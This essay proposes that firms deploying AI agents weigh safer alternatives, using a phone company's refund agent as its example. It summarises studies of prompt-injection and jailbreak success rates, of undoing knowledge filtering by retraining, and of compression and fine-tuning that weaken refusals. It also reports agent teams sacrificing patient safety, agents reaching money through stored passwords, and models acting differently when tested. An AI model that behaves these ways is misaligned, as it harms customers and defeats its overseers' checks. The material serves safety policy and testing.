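Shop receipts are a good example. Many printers use heat-sensitive paper containing bisphenol A, which helps the dye darken when heated but can interfere with hormones. Some manufacturers looked for another chemical that would do the same job and chose bisphenol S, a close relative that raises similar concerns. They might have considered a different kind of paper or printer if they had asked how to print a receipt, or email if they had asked how to give customers a record of a sale. Some customers, such as those buying a cup of coffee, may not want a record at all.

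The phone company can ask the same questions about its agent. In billing, the agent's function is to find a charge and explain it. If a third of customers' questions are about one badly worded charge, the company could rewrite that line of the bill so that neither an AI nor a person needs to explain it.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Procedures for Implementing NEPA; Processing of Department of the Army Permits* (2025) similarly tells the agency's own staff to discuss both other locations and "functional alternatives", such as substitutes for the project.

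A wider purpose admits more options, eventually too many. If the phone company stated its purpose as "improve customer satisfaction", it would have to consider cutting its prices. A sensible stopping point is the widest purpose that the people responsible for the deployment can act on. For example, the head of customer service can probably get a bill reworded but can't set prices.

### General-purpose AI

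The EU AI Act already requires providers to describe what their systems are for. It defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Including sales material stops a vendor from describing a limited tool to the regulator while advertising an all-purpose one to customers. But a provider can state a use without stating the result it is meant to achieve. "Ranking job applicants" would qualify, although the employer wants a shortlist of people who can do the job and could get one in other ways.

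The EU AI Act defines general-purpose models by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, so no single intended purpose covers them. But a company that gives a general-purpose system a new purpose in a high-risk area, such as hiring, takes on the duties of a provider under the Act.

A safer-alternatives rule can leave it to whoever puts the model to use to state the purpose. When a developer must do the analysis itself, for instance before publishing a model's weights, it should state the purpose of that decision, not of the whole model. Supervised access might be enough if the aim is to let outside researchers study the model, but it would not be if the aim is to let hospitals run it on their own computers.

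Developers can reasonably object to a purpose requirement on the grounds that unforeseen uses are part of a general-purpose product's value. An office assistant that can draft a contract, fix a spreadsheet and book a flight is attractive partly because the buyer doesn't have to predict what staff will ask for. Early spreadsheet makers sold their programs for budgets and forecasts, and people later used them for laboratory records and wedding plans too. A list of purposes written in advance would have left out much of the programs' value.

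This is a good argument for letting staff ask an assistant about anything, but a weaker one for letting it take any action. A firm could state its purpose as finding out which office tasks staff can do faster with AI, and run a six-month trial of an assistant that reads selected files and writes drafts. If permissions trigger the requirement, such an assistant might not need an analysis. When someone finds a use that needs more power, such as having the assistant send the contracts it drafts, the firm would write a purpose for that use. Some valuable uses would go undiscovered, because they become apparent only when an agent can act. That loss seems worth accepting for payments and deletions, which are hard to undo, but less so for booking a meeting room.

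### Drafting rules

The rule should require firms to state an outcome, not a means. A purpose should not name a technology, a vendor or a level of autonomy. It should also not bundle several tasks unless the firm can show that they belong together. Otherwise the phone company could repeat Marion's mistake by insisting on one agent for billing questions, refunds and cancellations. Cost should stay out of the purpose too. Under the wetlands rule, cost is a factor in whether an alternative is practicable, and the applicant has to support claims about it with evidence.

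Each purpose also needs a performance floor, the minimum result an alternative must achieve. Without one, the requirement could force a firm to accept a tool that is safe only because it does very little. If the floor is too high, the firm can use it to rule out every system except the one it prefers. The floor should therefore be based on what users need or what the current process achieves, not on the proposed system's test scores.

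| | Stated purpose | Evidence for the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | "Give customers a state-of-the-art AI agent that resolves any account problem in one conversation, at 30% lower cost" | None |
| Good | "Answer customers' questions about their bills. At least 95% of answers are correct, and 90% of customers get theirs within a minute" | Phone staff now answer 95% correctly; half of customers who wait longer than a minute hang up |

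The good statement allows a search page, a larger phone team, or a small model with read-only access to bills. The company would write a separate purpose for refunds, which have different hazards.

The firm has to measure performance precisely enough to apply the floor. If it tests an alternative on 400 randomly chosen questions, a score near 95% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. With 100 questions, the margin is about four points. An alternative that scores 94% may therefore meet the floor, and the firm should test it further before rejecting it.

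The drawback of floors is that performance above them doesn't count. Suppose the proposed agent gets 99% of answers right, the safer tool gets 96%, and both meet the floor. At 100,000 questions a month, the safer tool gives 3,000 more wrong answers. The firm should be able to argue for a higher floor by showing how those errors affect customers, for example how many pay a charge they don't owe.

Finally, a reviewer outside the firm must be able to reject a purpose. The Corps' procedures are a reasonable model. Applicants may offer their own statement of purpose, and the official statement must take their goals into account, but the Corps' district engineer defines the purpose using independent judgement. This power is of little use if the reviewer doesn't exercise it. In a 1989 decision, reproduced in U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2007), headquarters criticised the New Orleans district's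 handling of the Plantation Landing project. The district had identified several less damaging alternatives but dismissed them because the applicant said they did not suit his purposes, treating him as the authority on what was practicable.

The reviewer should rule on the purpose before the firm does the rest of the analysis, and should explain any rejection by naming a plausible alternative that the wording excludes. The reviewer should not choose the firm's business, so it can tell the phone company to remove "AI agent" from its purpose, but not to stop answering billing questions. This line is harder to draw for a company whose product is the agent, and in that case the reviewer would do better to examine the purposes of the customers who deploy it.

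## Which alternatives must be considered

After stating its purpose, a firm has to list the ways of meeting it. If the rule doesn't specify which kinds of alternatives to include, the firm can compare its preferred agent with two near-copies. California's refinery rule, the Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, prevents this by naming the categories of safety measures. A review team must document the measures against each hazard, beginning with those that eliminate it and ending with procedures.

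An AI rule could require companies to consider at least the nine alternatives below. The example is again the phone company, which now wants to use an agent to refund customers the company has overcharged. The agent would run on a top-tier model, read customers' emails and accounts, and send the refunds itself.

| Option | Hazard it removes | Hazard it leaves | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
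| No deployment | Everything the agent could do wrong | The problem the agent was meant to solve | The whole benefit |
| Existing non-AI process, such as a larger refunds team | The same | Human error and fraud by staff | Wages, slower service |
| Conventional software | Hidden instructions in emails | Bugs, repeated in every case | Handles only foreseen cases |
| Narrow model | Open-ended output | Wrong labels | Needs examples, fails on new kinds of request |
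| Smaller general model | Some dangerous skills | Mistakes, and every permission | Weak on long tasks |
| Model with hazardous knowledge removed | Expert help with, say, a biological weapon | Mistakes, and every permission | Weaker in neighbouring subjects |
| Same model, fewer permissions | The actions withdrawn | Bad advice and bad drafts | Someone else must act |
| Human approval | None, but it stops some bad actions | Whatever the approver overlooks | Staff time, delay |
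| Filters or monitoring | None, but they stop some bad requests and actions | Whatever they miss | Legitimate work blocked |

The firm should apply the order separately to each hazard. A smaller model may lack the information needed to help someone build a weapon, but it can still refund the wrong customer. For mistaken refunds, withdrawing the model's permission to issue them should rank above changing the model.

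### Options without a general-purpose model

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A refund script might refund the second charge when the same charge appears twice on one bill. It never interprets the customer's email, so a fraudster can't hide an instruction there. But if the script treats the charges for two phones on a family plan as a duplicate, it could pay out thousands of refunds overnight.

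A narrow model learns one task from examples. In this case it could assign each email a label from a fixed set, such as "double charge" or "late fee", and ordinary software would determine what happens next. It will sometimes assign the wrong label, but it can't write to a customer or use a tool.

A small language model trained for one kind of work is a looser version of this, because it still produces free text. *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports strong results from small models trained to use tools, but open-ended tasks and very long inputs remained hard for them. The phone company probably already has the training examples in its records of past refunds.

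### Smaller general models

Belcak and colleagues argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that small models can handle most of an agent's model calls, because those calls are narrow and repetitive. They define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant roughly under 10 billion parameters. They put the cost of running one at a tenth to a thirtieth of a large model's. They also estimate that small models could take over 40%, 60% and 70% of the calls in three open-source agents, but they base these estimates on their judgement of how the agents work rather than on tests.

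Tests from 2026 mostly support them on short tasks. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, compared nine models inside a working home-automation system. The best all-round model run locally was statistically level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on four of five kinds of call, and clearly worse only at writing code (40 of 50 cases against 50 of 50). However, the samples were small and could have hidden real differences. On calls to operate devices, for example, the two models differed on five cases, and Sonnet 5 was right in all five. The local model also had 26 billion parameters, which is not small by Belcak and colleagues' standard.

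*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 downloadable models against OpenAI's GPT-5 on 30 tasks. The best downloadable model passed 60.0% of its runs and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. On long plans with many constraints, GPT-5 passed 10% and the best downloadable model passed none. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the gap between small models and today's best.

Long tasks are hard because errors accumulate. According to *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), research by Mittal found that the success rate falls with the number of steps roughly as if each step had the same chance of success, and that this chance rises with model size. If the chance is *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right would complete a three-step refund 97% of the time and a 50-step fraud investigation 61% of the time. At 95% per step, the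 figures are 86% and 8%. A small model may therefore be reliable enough for refunds but not for investigating billing fraud.

Small models are not reliably more cautious. One that Kasnesis and colleagues tested acted on 87% of requests for devices the building didn't have. Across all the models, three-quarters of the commands issued in response to such requests named a real but wrong device, so a filter that checked for valid names would have let them through. For the phone company, the equivalent error is refunding a real customer who isn't owed a refund.

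The smallest model in the test made no errors when acting on its own because it took no actions. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a harder test, where small models made about a tenth as many changes to records as larger ones because they rarely got far enough to make any. An alternative that looks safe because it rarely acts will fail the performance floor.

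### Models with hazardous knowledge removed

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large amount of text. A developer can filter out hazardous text before pretraining or try to make the finished model unlearn the hazardous knowledge. Researchers often test both methods on medical knowledge because small experimental models can't learn enough about weapons to give meaningful results.

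Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a classifier to identify medical tokens in the training data and hid only those, keeping the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents instead reduced performance only to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

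Putting the knowledge back takes far less effort than the 7,000 suggests. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, retrained filtered models on medical articles until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. They also tried suppression, which means running a training step in reverse on medical documents at regular intervals during pretraining, so that the model gets worse at them. These are their results for models of about 1 billion parameters:

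| Method | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering out documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering out tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering out documents, with suppression | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made the filtering about 20 times as hard to undo. Still, two million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or about 0.01% of the pretraining text. Good instructions for a weapon may be harder to find than medical articles, which are easy to download, so the filtering could be harder to undo in practice. All four methods also made the models worse at biology, though filtering out documents did the least harm.

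Whether the removal lasts depends on who holds the weights. If the developer keeps them and doesn't let customers retrain the model, the knowledge stays out, although a model with web search can look up some of what its training left out. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable text can start training the knowledge back in.

A deployer can't filter a model's training data, so it can choose a filtered model only if a developer sells one. Developers should therefore have the duty to consider filtering, especially before they publish weights. Some developers already filter their data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a biological model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. A vaccine researcher might need that data. The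 phone company would lose nothing without it, but would also gain little, because the main hazard in its deployment is the power to send money.

### Fewer permissions

Permissions work outside the model. The agent can try to send a refund, but the payment system rejects the request because the agent's credentials don't cover it. If the agent is only told not to send refunds, it still can. In *Declarative Skills*, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, made an unauthorised change in 41.7% of tasks. Written instructions cut that to 15.6%, but also lowered the model's success rate by about nine percentage points.

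An agent with narrower access may complete fewer tasks. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested one mid-sized model on 729 business tasks. With a command line, on which an agent can run almost any program, the model completed 46.1% of them. With a fixed set of tools it completed 23.4%, though at lower cost. The experiment compared kinds of access, and an agent with a command line can still have limited credentials, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much performance is lost when a permission is withdrawn.

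It is harder to decide whether a withdrawn permission counts as inherent safety. The refinery rule and Contra Costa Health both use a "permanent and inseparable" test, which, read literally, excludes any setting that an administrator can reverse.

Safety changes at chemical plants can also be reversed, so the practical test is what it would take to bring the hazard back. A waterworks that has switched to bleach could buy chlorine tanks again, but it would need money, contractors and time. Under the refinery rule, redesigning a high-pressure system to run at ordinary pressure counts as inherent safety, but just turning down a valve on the old system presumably wouldn't.

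| How the company stops the agent sending refunds | What would bring the hazard back | Suggested class |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the agent's prompt | The model ignores it | Procedural safeguard |
| A setting in the company's own software | One administrator changes it | Active safeguard |
| The payment provider never issued the agent a credential for refunds | Two directors sign a new mandate | Inherent, while the mandate stands |
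| The agent's only tool has no refund function | Someone writes and installs new software | Inherent |

The last two rows hold only if the agent has no other route to the money. An agent with a command line might find a colleague's stored password, and one with a web browser might open the refund page that staff use.

Classing a withdrawn permission as an inherent measure strengthens the case for withdrawing it, because the refinery rule requires firms to recommend inherent measures "to the greatest extent feasible". But a firm could then claim that the hazard is gone and switch off its monitoring. A drafter can avoid this by treating every withdrawn permission as inherent when deciding what the firm must consider first, but counting it as permanent only if it passes the test in the table.

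### Human approval, filters and monitoring

The refinery hierarchy ranks procedures last, which would put human approval below an automatic monitor. The list here ranks approval above a monitor if software enforces the approval. A payment system can hold every refund until a clerk releases it, whereas a monitor lets through any problem it fails to recognise. Approval loses this advantage when clerks release refunds without reading them. Reviewing 10,000 refunds a month at two minutes each also takes 333 hours, or more than two full-time staff.

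A filter is usually a second model that reads requests or answers and blocks the ones it judges harmful. Rathi and Radford note that people still find easy ways around filters. Stricter filters catch more harmful content, but they also block more honest users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes keeping a deliberately wide safety margin on cybersecurity requests while the company works to reduce false alarms.

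### When two products are the same model

Product names are a poor guide to what counts as a separate alternative. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is on general sale with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference.

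When Fable's filters flag a question, a weaker model usually answers it, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Opus 4.8 handles cybersecurity questions and Opus 5 handles biology questions. Choosing Fable over Mythos therefore adds a safeguard but doesn't change the underlying capability. Switching to a weaker model is a real substitution, but it happens only for questions the filters flag.

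Opus 5.5 is a separate model, and Anthropic recommends starting with it for most everyday coding and knowledge work. A firm that wanted Fable for routine refunds should have to explain why its supplier's advice doesn't apply. Sometimes it could, because Fable's lead varies by test. Fable scores 66.1% against Opus 5.5's 61.2% on one of the knowledge-work tests in Anthropic's table, but 41.3% against 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects.

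Opus 5.5 poses less of a cyber hazard than Mythos 5.2, but the hazard is still substantial. Without safeguards, it scores 67.6% on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, compared with 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. It also equals or beats the previous version, Mythos 5.1, on every cyber test in its system card. A rule that only required firms to use the second-best model would soon have them using capabilities that developers had recently restricted.

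The phone company should care more about how a model handles money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse. This is welcome, but the model can still send a refund if it has permission.

### Options listed only to be rejected

A firm can satisfy a requirement to list alternatives by choosing ones that are sure to fail. In the results from Kasnesis and colleagues, the smallest model scored 34% on operating devices, while a 12-billion-parameter model scored 96%. A firm that tested only the smallest could truthfully report that a small model had failed. Testing the next size up may not help, since one 4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 2-billion version from the same family.

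For each category of alternative, the rule should require the firm to name the strongest version it could find and say where it looked. The firm should prepare any alternative it tests as carefully as its preferred option, including with suitable tools and instructions written for that model. The reviewer should also be able to add an option. But the firm doesn't need to test every alternative. For example, if the law requires refunds within 14 days and the backlog is two months, the firm can rule out "no deployment" in one sentence.

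### Combinations

Nine options make 502 combinations of two or more, so no rule can require a firm to consider them all. A rule can instead require the firm to divide the job into steps and choose an option for each. For refunds, a script could repay obvious double charges up to £30, a narrow model could sort the remaining emails, and a clerk could decide those cases. A large model could draft the replies without access to any account.

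Kasnesis and colleagues tried something similar in a live home. They used Sonnet 5 only to plan and write code, and local models for the other steps. They left out three cases that failed for reasons unrelated to the models. Of the remaining 43 requests, this system handled 39 correctly, the same number as Sonnet 5 alone, at 28% of the cost. Local models alone handled 35 correctly.

*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends a different combination, in which a small model handles most cases and a large one handles the hardest. This saves money, but it could be risky if the large model is the hazard, because an attacker may be able to reach it by making a request look difficult. Kasnesis and colleagues avoided this risk by deciding in advance which model would handle each type of step.

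### Alternatives that only a competitor sells

The refinery rule requires teams to consider measures "achieved in practice" anywhere in refining and related industries, as well as those that public agencies have required or recommended. An AI rule should be as broad and include other suppliers' models, since a deployer can usually buy from another supplier. Similarly, a builder under the wetlands rule may have to consider land it doesn't own. In Anthropic's own table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%. Those scores measure usefulness, not safety, but they make it hard for a deployer to argue that only one supplier's model can do the work.

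Nobody can expect a developer to sell a rival's model, but it can consider the rival's methods. For example, if one laboratory has published a way to filter training data, others that don't use it should have to say why. They can't be expected to copy a method that the rival keeps secret.

A safer product should be considered even if only one company sells it. The rule could give that company power over the price, so the feasibility assessment should include the price. A product should count as an alternative only if the firm can buy it and test it on its own cases, since a vendor's marketing material is weak evidence. A product available only to approved customers, like Mythos, should count only for firms that qualify.

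## Showing that one configuration is safer than another

Once a firm has listed its alternatives, it has to find out which of them are safer, and intuition is a poor guide. In recent experiments, smaller models have often been less safe than top-tier ones, and teams of specialised agents have often been less safe than one agent that does everything. The phone company might expect the opposite in both cases.

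### How a comparative test works

Suppose the company is choosing between a top-tier model and a small model, either of which would send refunds itself. A fair test has five steps:

1. Collect the cases. The company draws past refund requests at random, adds some hostile ones, and gives both configurations the same set in a copy of its payment system where no real money moves.
2. Attack both equally hard. Testers get the same hours and computing budget against each configuration, and can adapt their attacks to it.
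3. Pair the runs. Every case goes through both configurations, and the company compares the results case by case.
4. Weight the harms. Sending £20 to the wrong customer counts for less than emailing someone's bank details to a stranger. The company fixes the weights before it sees any results.
5. Measure usefulness in the same runs, and check it against the performance floor.

Testing two configurations with equal attack effort is difficult. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models through instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages. The organisers concealed the models' names so that people would not choose targets by reputation. They then replayed a sample of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against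 Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5. If a firm replays a fixed set of attacks, its result will therefore depend on which model the attackers developed them against.

The testers also need enough time. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how robustness changes as an attacker uses more computation, and in one of its experiments the risk rose at first and then levelled off. A test that stops early could miss most of the risk, and it might miss more for one configuration than for the other.

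Pairing matters because averages can hide changes in individual answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites earlier work in which compressing a model changed 5% to 13.6% of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. A paired test would show the phone company which customers had started to get wrong answers.

Firms often use another model to mark the results. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) compared an automated marker's judgments with a person's on a sample of replies from 12 models. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for the model that attackers beat least often and 0.71 for the one they beat most often. Because the marking was least reliable for the weakest models, people should recheck a sample from each configuration.

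Tests must measure usefulness in the same runs as resistance to attacks, because a model can resist an attack just by failing at every task. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that some models avoided following instructions hidden in web pages only because they failed before producing a usable answer.

### How many trials a comparison needs

A configuration that passes every test may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the firm can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%.

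The rule is approximate for very small samples, but exact calculations also leave a lot of uncertainty. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compared 182 runs of Claude Sonnet with 19 runs of the smaller Claude Haiku. Haiku committed no violations when debugging code, but only about five of its runs involved debugging, so its true violation rate on that task could have been as high as 45%.

Comparing two configurations takes far more trials. The usual formula for the number per configuration is

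*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices. If the configurations are equally safe, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time (the significance level). If they really differ by the stated amount, it will detect this 80% of the time (the power).

| Failure rates to tell apart | Trials per configuration |
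|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 47,000 |
| 1 in a million and 1 in 2 million | about 47 million |

Testing both configurations on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. If the safer configuration fails only on cases where the other one also fails, about 1,600 cases are enough to tell a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate. If the two fail on unrelated cases, sharing cases doesn't reduce the number needed. The cases also have to differ from each other. Running the same 47 requests 100 times would show how consistent a model is but reveal little about how it handles other customers.

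A firm that prefers the riskier configuration can run a small test, find "no significant difference" and present that as proof of equal safety. Suppose each configuration fails three times in 300 trials. The true failure rates could still differ by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the measured rate of 1%. The rule should require firms to report this range, and it must also specify who bears the burden of proof when the range is wide.

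Testing alone won't work for rare catastrophes. To show that a disaster happens less than once in a million refunds, the phone company would need three million trials without one. At 10,000 refunds a month, one company would see a one-in-a-million failure about every eight years, but if a hundred companies ran the same agent, one of them would see it about once a month. Average rates are even less reassuring when users are hostile, because someone who can send 200 different messages, each with a 0.5% chance of success, should expect to succeed once. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

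The limits on what a configuration can do are better evidence about catastrophes than trials are. If the payment provider rejects any refund above £50, testers can confirm this in an afternoon, and the limit holds however the model behaves. Trials are still useful for the smaller failures that might lead up to a disaster, such as refunds a clerk stops just in time, because these happen often enough to count.

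### One agent or several

A firm might propose to replace one powerful agent with a team of agents that each do a small part of the job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether this is safer by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They made this comparison with five Claude models, running each set-up about 30 times per model.

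In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which requirement to sacrifice. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

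On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the model alone, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but much less on the news task. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to give one agent the authority to enforce it.

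These gaps are probably larger than a typical firm would see, since Srinivasan and colleagues chose two programming tasks on which earlier research had found a gap. The teams also saved money by treating fewer patients, so they made a different trade-off rather than simply doing worse work. But the result is a good reason to test a team as a whole. If one refund agent reads the email, another decides and a third pays, fraud may go unchecked because each agent relies on another to check for it.

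The choice is different when the agents work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared giving each user a separate agent with having one shared agent serve everyone. They built 77 scenarios in which users competed for something limited and tested up to five models, usually with 20 runs per scenario and set-up. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, where the separate agents could message each other:

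| Setting | Measure | Separate agents | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Programmers trying to get fixes into a software release | The same | 81% | 92% |
| Urgent patients booking at a full clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the shared agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often. Most of these measures are about how well the agents served the group, not about safety. But the shared agent also did better on the nine group scenarios that involved safety, such as one where a user had to eat early because of a medication schedule.

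Better instructions reversed the result in the clinic. When Paliskara and colleagues told the separate agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives, their success rate rose to 95.3%, well above the shared agent's. A firm could therefore make either design score higher by preparing it more carefully than the other.

The group orders also show why a test needs a control. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs of Opus 5 with a rule that the agent must read its messages before paying, and 73.1% succeeded. But 45.5% succeeded when they repeated the runs without changing anything, so the rule can't be credited with all of the successes.

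These scores don't account for the risk that one successful attack on a shared agent could expose every user, because the agent needs access to all their requests. With separate agents, an attacker might reach only one person's data.

### Smaller, compressed and fine-tuned models

Smaller models tend to be easier to manipulate than larger ones from the same family. Pal sent the 12 models the same 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to trick a model into complying. The jailbreaks worked on 70.8% of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, 51.2% of requests to the 7-billion-parameter model and 12.6% of requests to the 72-billion-parameter model. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers succeeded in 1.3% of attempts on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and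 0.5% on Opus 4.5, the largest.

Size is a poor guide to attack resistance across model families. Attackers succeeded against Google's highly capable Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5% of attempts, the highest rate in the competition, and Dziemian and colleagues found no statistically significant link between capability and resistance across the 13 models. There are exceptions even within a family. *INFUSE* (2026) found that hidden instructions compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

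Pal's comparison also has a flaw that firms could easily repeat. The small models ran in compressed form on a local computer while the large ones ran on commercial services, so compression rather than size may explain some of the difference.

Compression stores a model's learned numbers less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. This can weaken its safety training even when its answers look as good as before, though a firm might regard the compressed version as the same model. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and compression method. In nine of them, output quality held steady or improved while the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. All the models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

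The effect of compression on safety varies between models. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compressed two Qwen3 models to four bits per number. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 57% to 78%, although 42% of its answers had also become repetitive nonsense. The 4-billion-parameter model's compliance rose from 15% to 19%, which could be chance with 300 requests. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that compression often made some models less harmful, though the largest reductions in harmfulness often came from models that could no longer answer properly.

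A refund agent has to follow a procedure, and refusing harmful requests is a small part of its work. *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026) is more relevant here because it found that compressed models could pass standard quality checks and still invent steps when carrying out a procedure. The phone company's agent might, for example, add a step that refunds a customer twice.

A firm would usually turn a general model into a specialist by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of one kind of work. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training even if the examples are harmless. *SafeTune* (2026) measured refusal rates for 16 combinations of model and subject, and they fell in 15, by 0.3 to 64.5 percentage points. Training on mathematics did little damage. A medical assistant trained on 8,000 consultations kept nearly all of its score on medical exam questions, but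 its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 87% to 57.5%.

Standard tests can miss this damage. *SafeTune* also describes a model whose general refusal rate fell by only four points after it was trained on 1,035 loan decisions. But when asked hostile questions about lending, the model gave reasons based on characteristics such as sex or religion in 96% of its answers, up from 67% before the training. Specialist training can also make a model safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medically trained model was consistently safer than the model it came from, but three others were worse.

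### Regrettable substitution

The switch from bisphenol A to bisphenol S in shop receipts was a regrettable substitution. Regulators in several countries restricted bisphenol A in baby bottles from about 2010, and the EU limited it in receipt paper from 2020. Laboratory studies have since found that bisphenol S affects the same hormones, often about as strongly.

The switch from bisphenol A to bisphenol S looked reasonable partly because scientists had studied bisphenol S much less and so knew of fewer problems with it. A comparison that counts only known hazards will favour whatever people have studied least. It can likewise favour a model released last month that has no recorded incidents because hardly anyone has used it.

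A weaker model can be a regrettable substitution even if it has none of the dangerous skills of the model it replaces. If the phone company's top-tier model gets 1% of refunds wrong and the small model gets 3% wrong, switching adds 200 errors a month at 10,000 refunds a month. The small model may also need wider permissions. For example, if it can't write a precise database query, an engineer might let it read the whole customer table. And if it is too weak to be useful, staff may paste customers' emails into a chatbot on their own phones, where the company has no safeguards.

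The firm should test the alternative with the permissions it will have in use, and check after a few months how staff are using it. But firms can also use the risk of regrettable substitution as an excuse, because anyone can imagine how a new system might turn out worse. A firm that rejects an alternative for this reason should have to show the extra harm in a test, or at least explain how it would happen and how often.

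### When an option is safer in one way and worse in another

Most comparisons will be mixed. The figures in this table are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

| Configuration | Wrong refunds per 10,000 | Data leaks per 10,000 | Most it could lose in one night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier model sends refunds | 100 | 4 | £200,000 |
| Small model sends refunds | 300 | 2 | £200,000 |
| Top-tier model drafts, clerk sends | 40 | 4 | £2,000 |

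The easiest case is dominance, where one option is at least as safe on every harm and safer on at least one. Drafting dominates letting the top-tier model send refunds, so the company doesn't need to decide how bad a leak is compared with a wrong refund. Dominance is the least disputable basis for comparison, but it becomes rarer as the list of harms grows. A firm can therefore avoid a finding of dominance by adding a harm on which its preferred option does slightly better.

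Neither of the two models that send refunds dominates the other, so the company needs weights to compare them. Suppose a wrong refund does £30 of harm and a leak does £2,000. The top-tier model then causes £11,000 of harm per 10,000 refunds and the small model £13,000. If a leak does £5,000 of harm instead, the totals are £23,000 and £19,000, so the small model is safer. The two models do equal harm when a leak does £3,000 of harm. Reporting that break-even point is more honest than reporting one total, because a reader can judge whether £3,000 is plausible.

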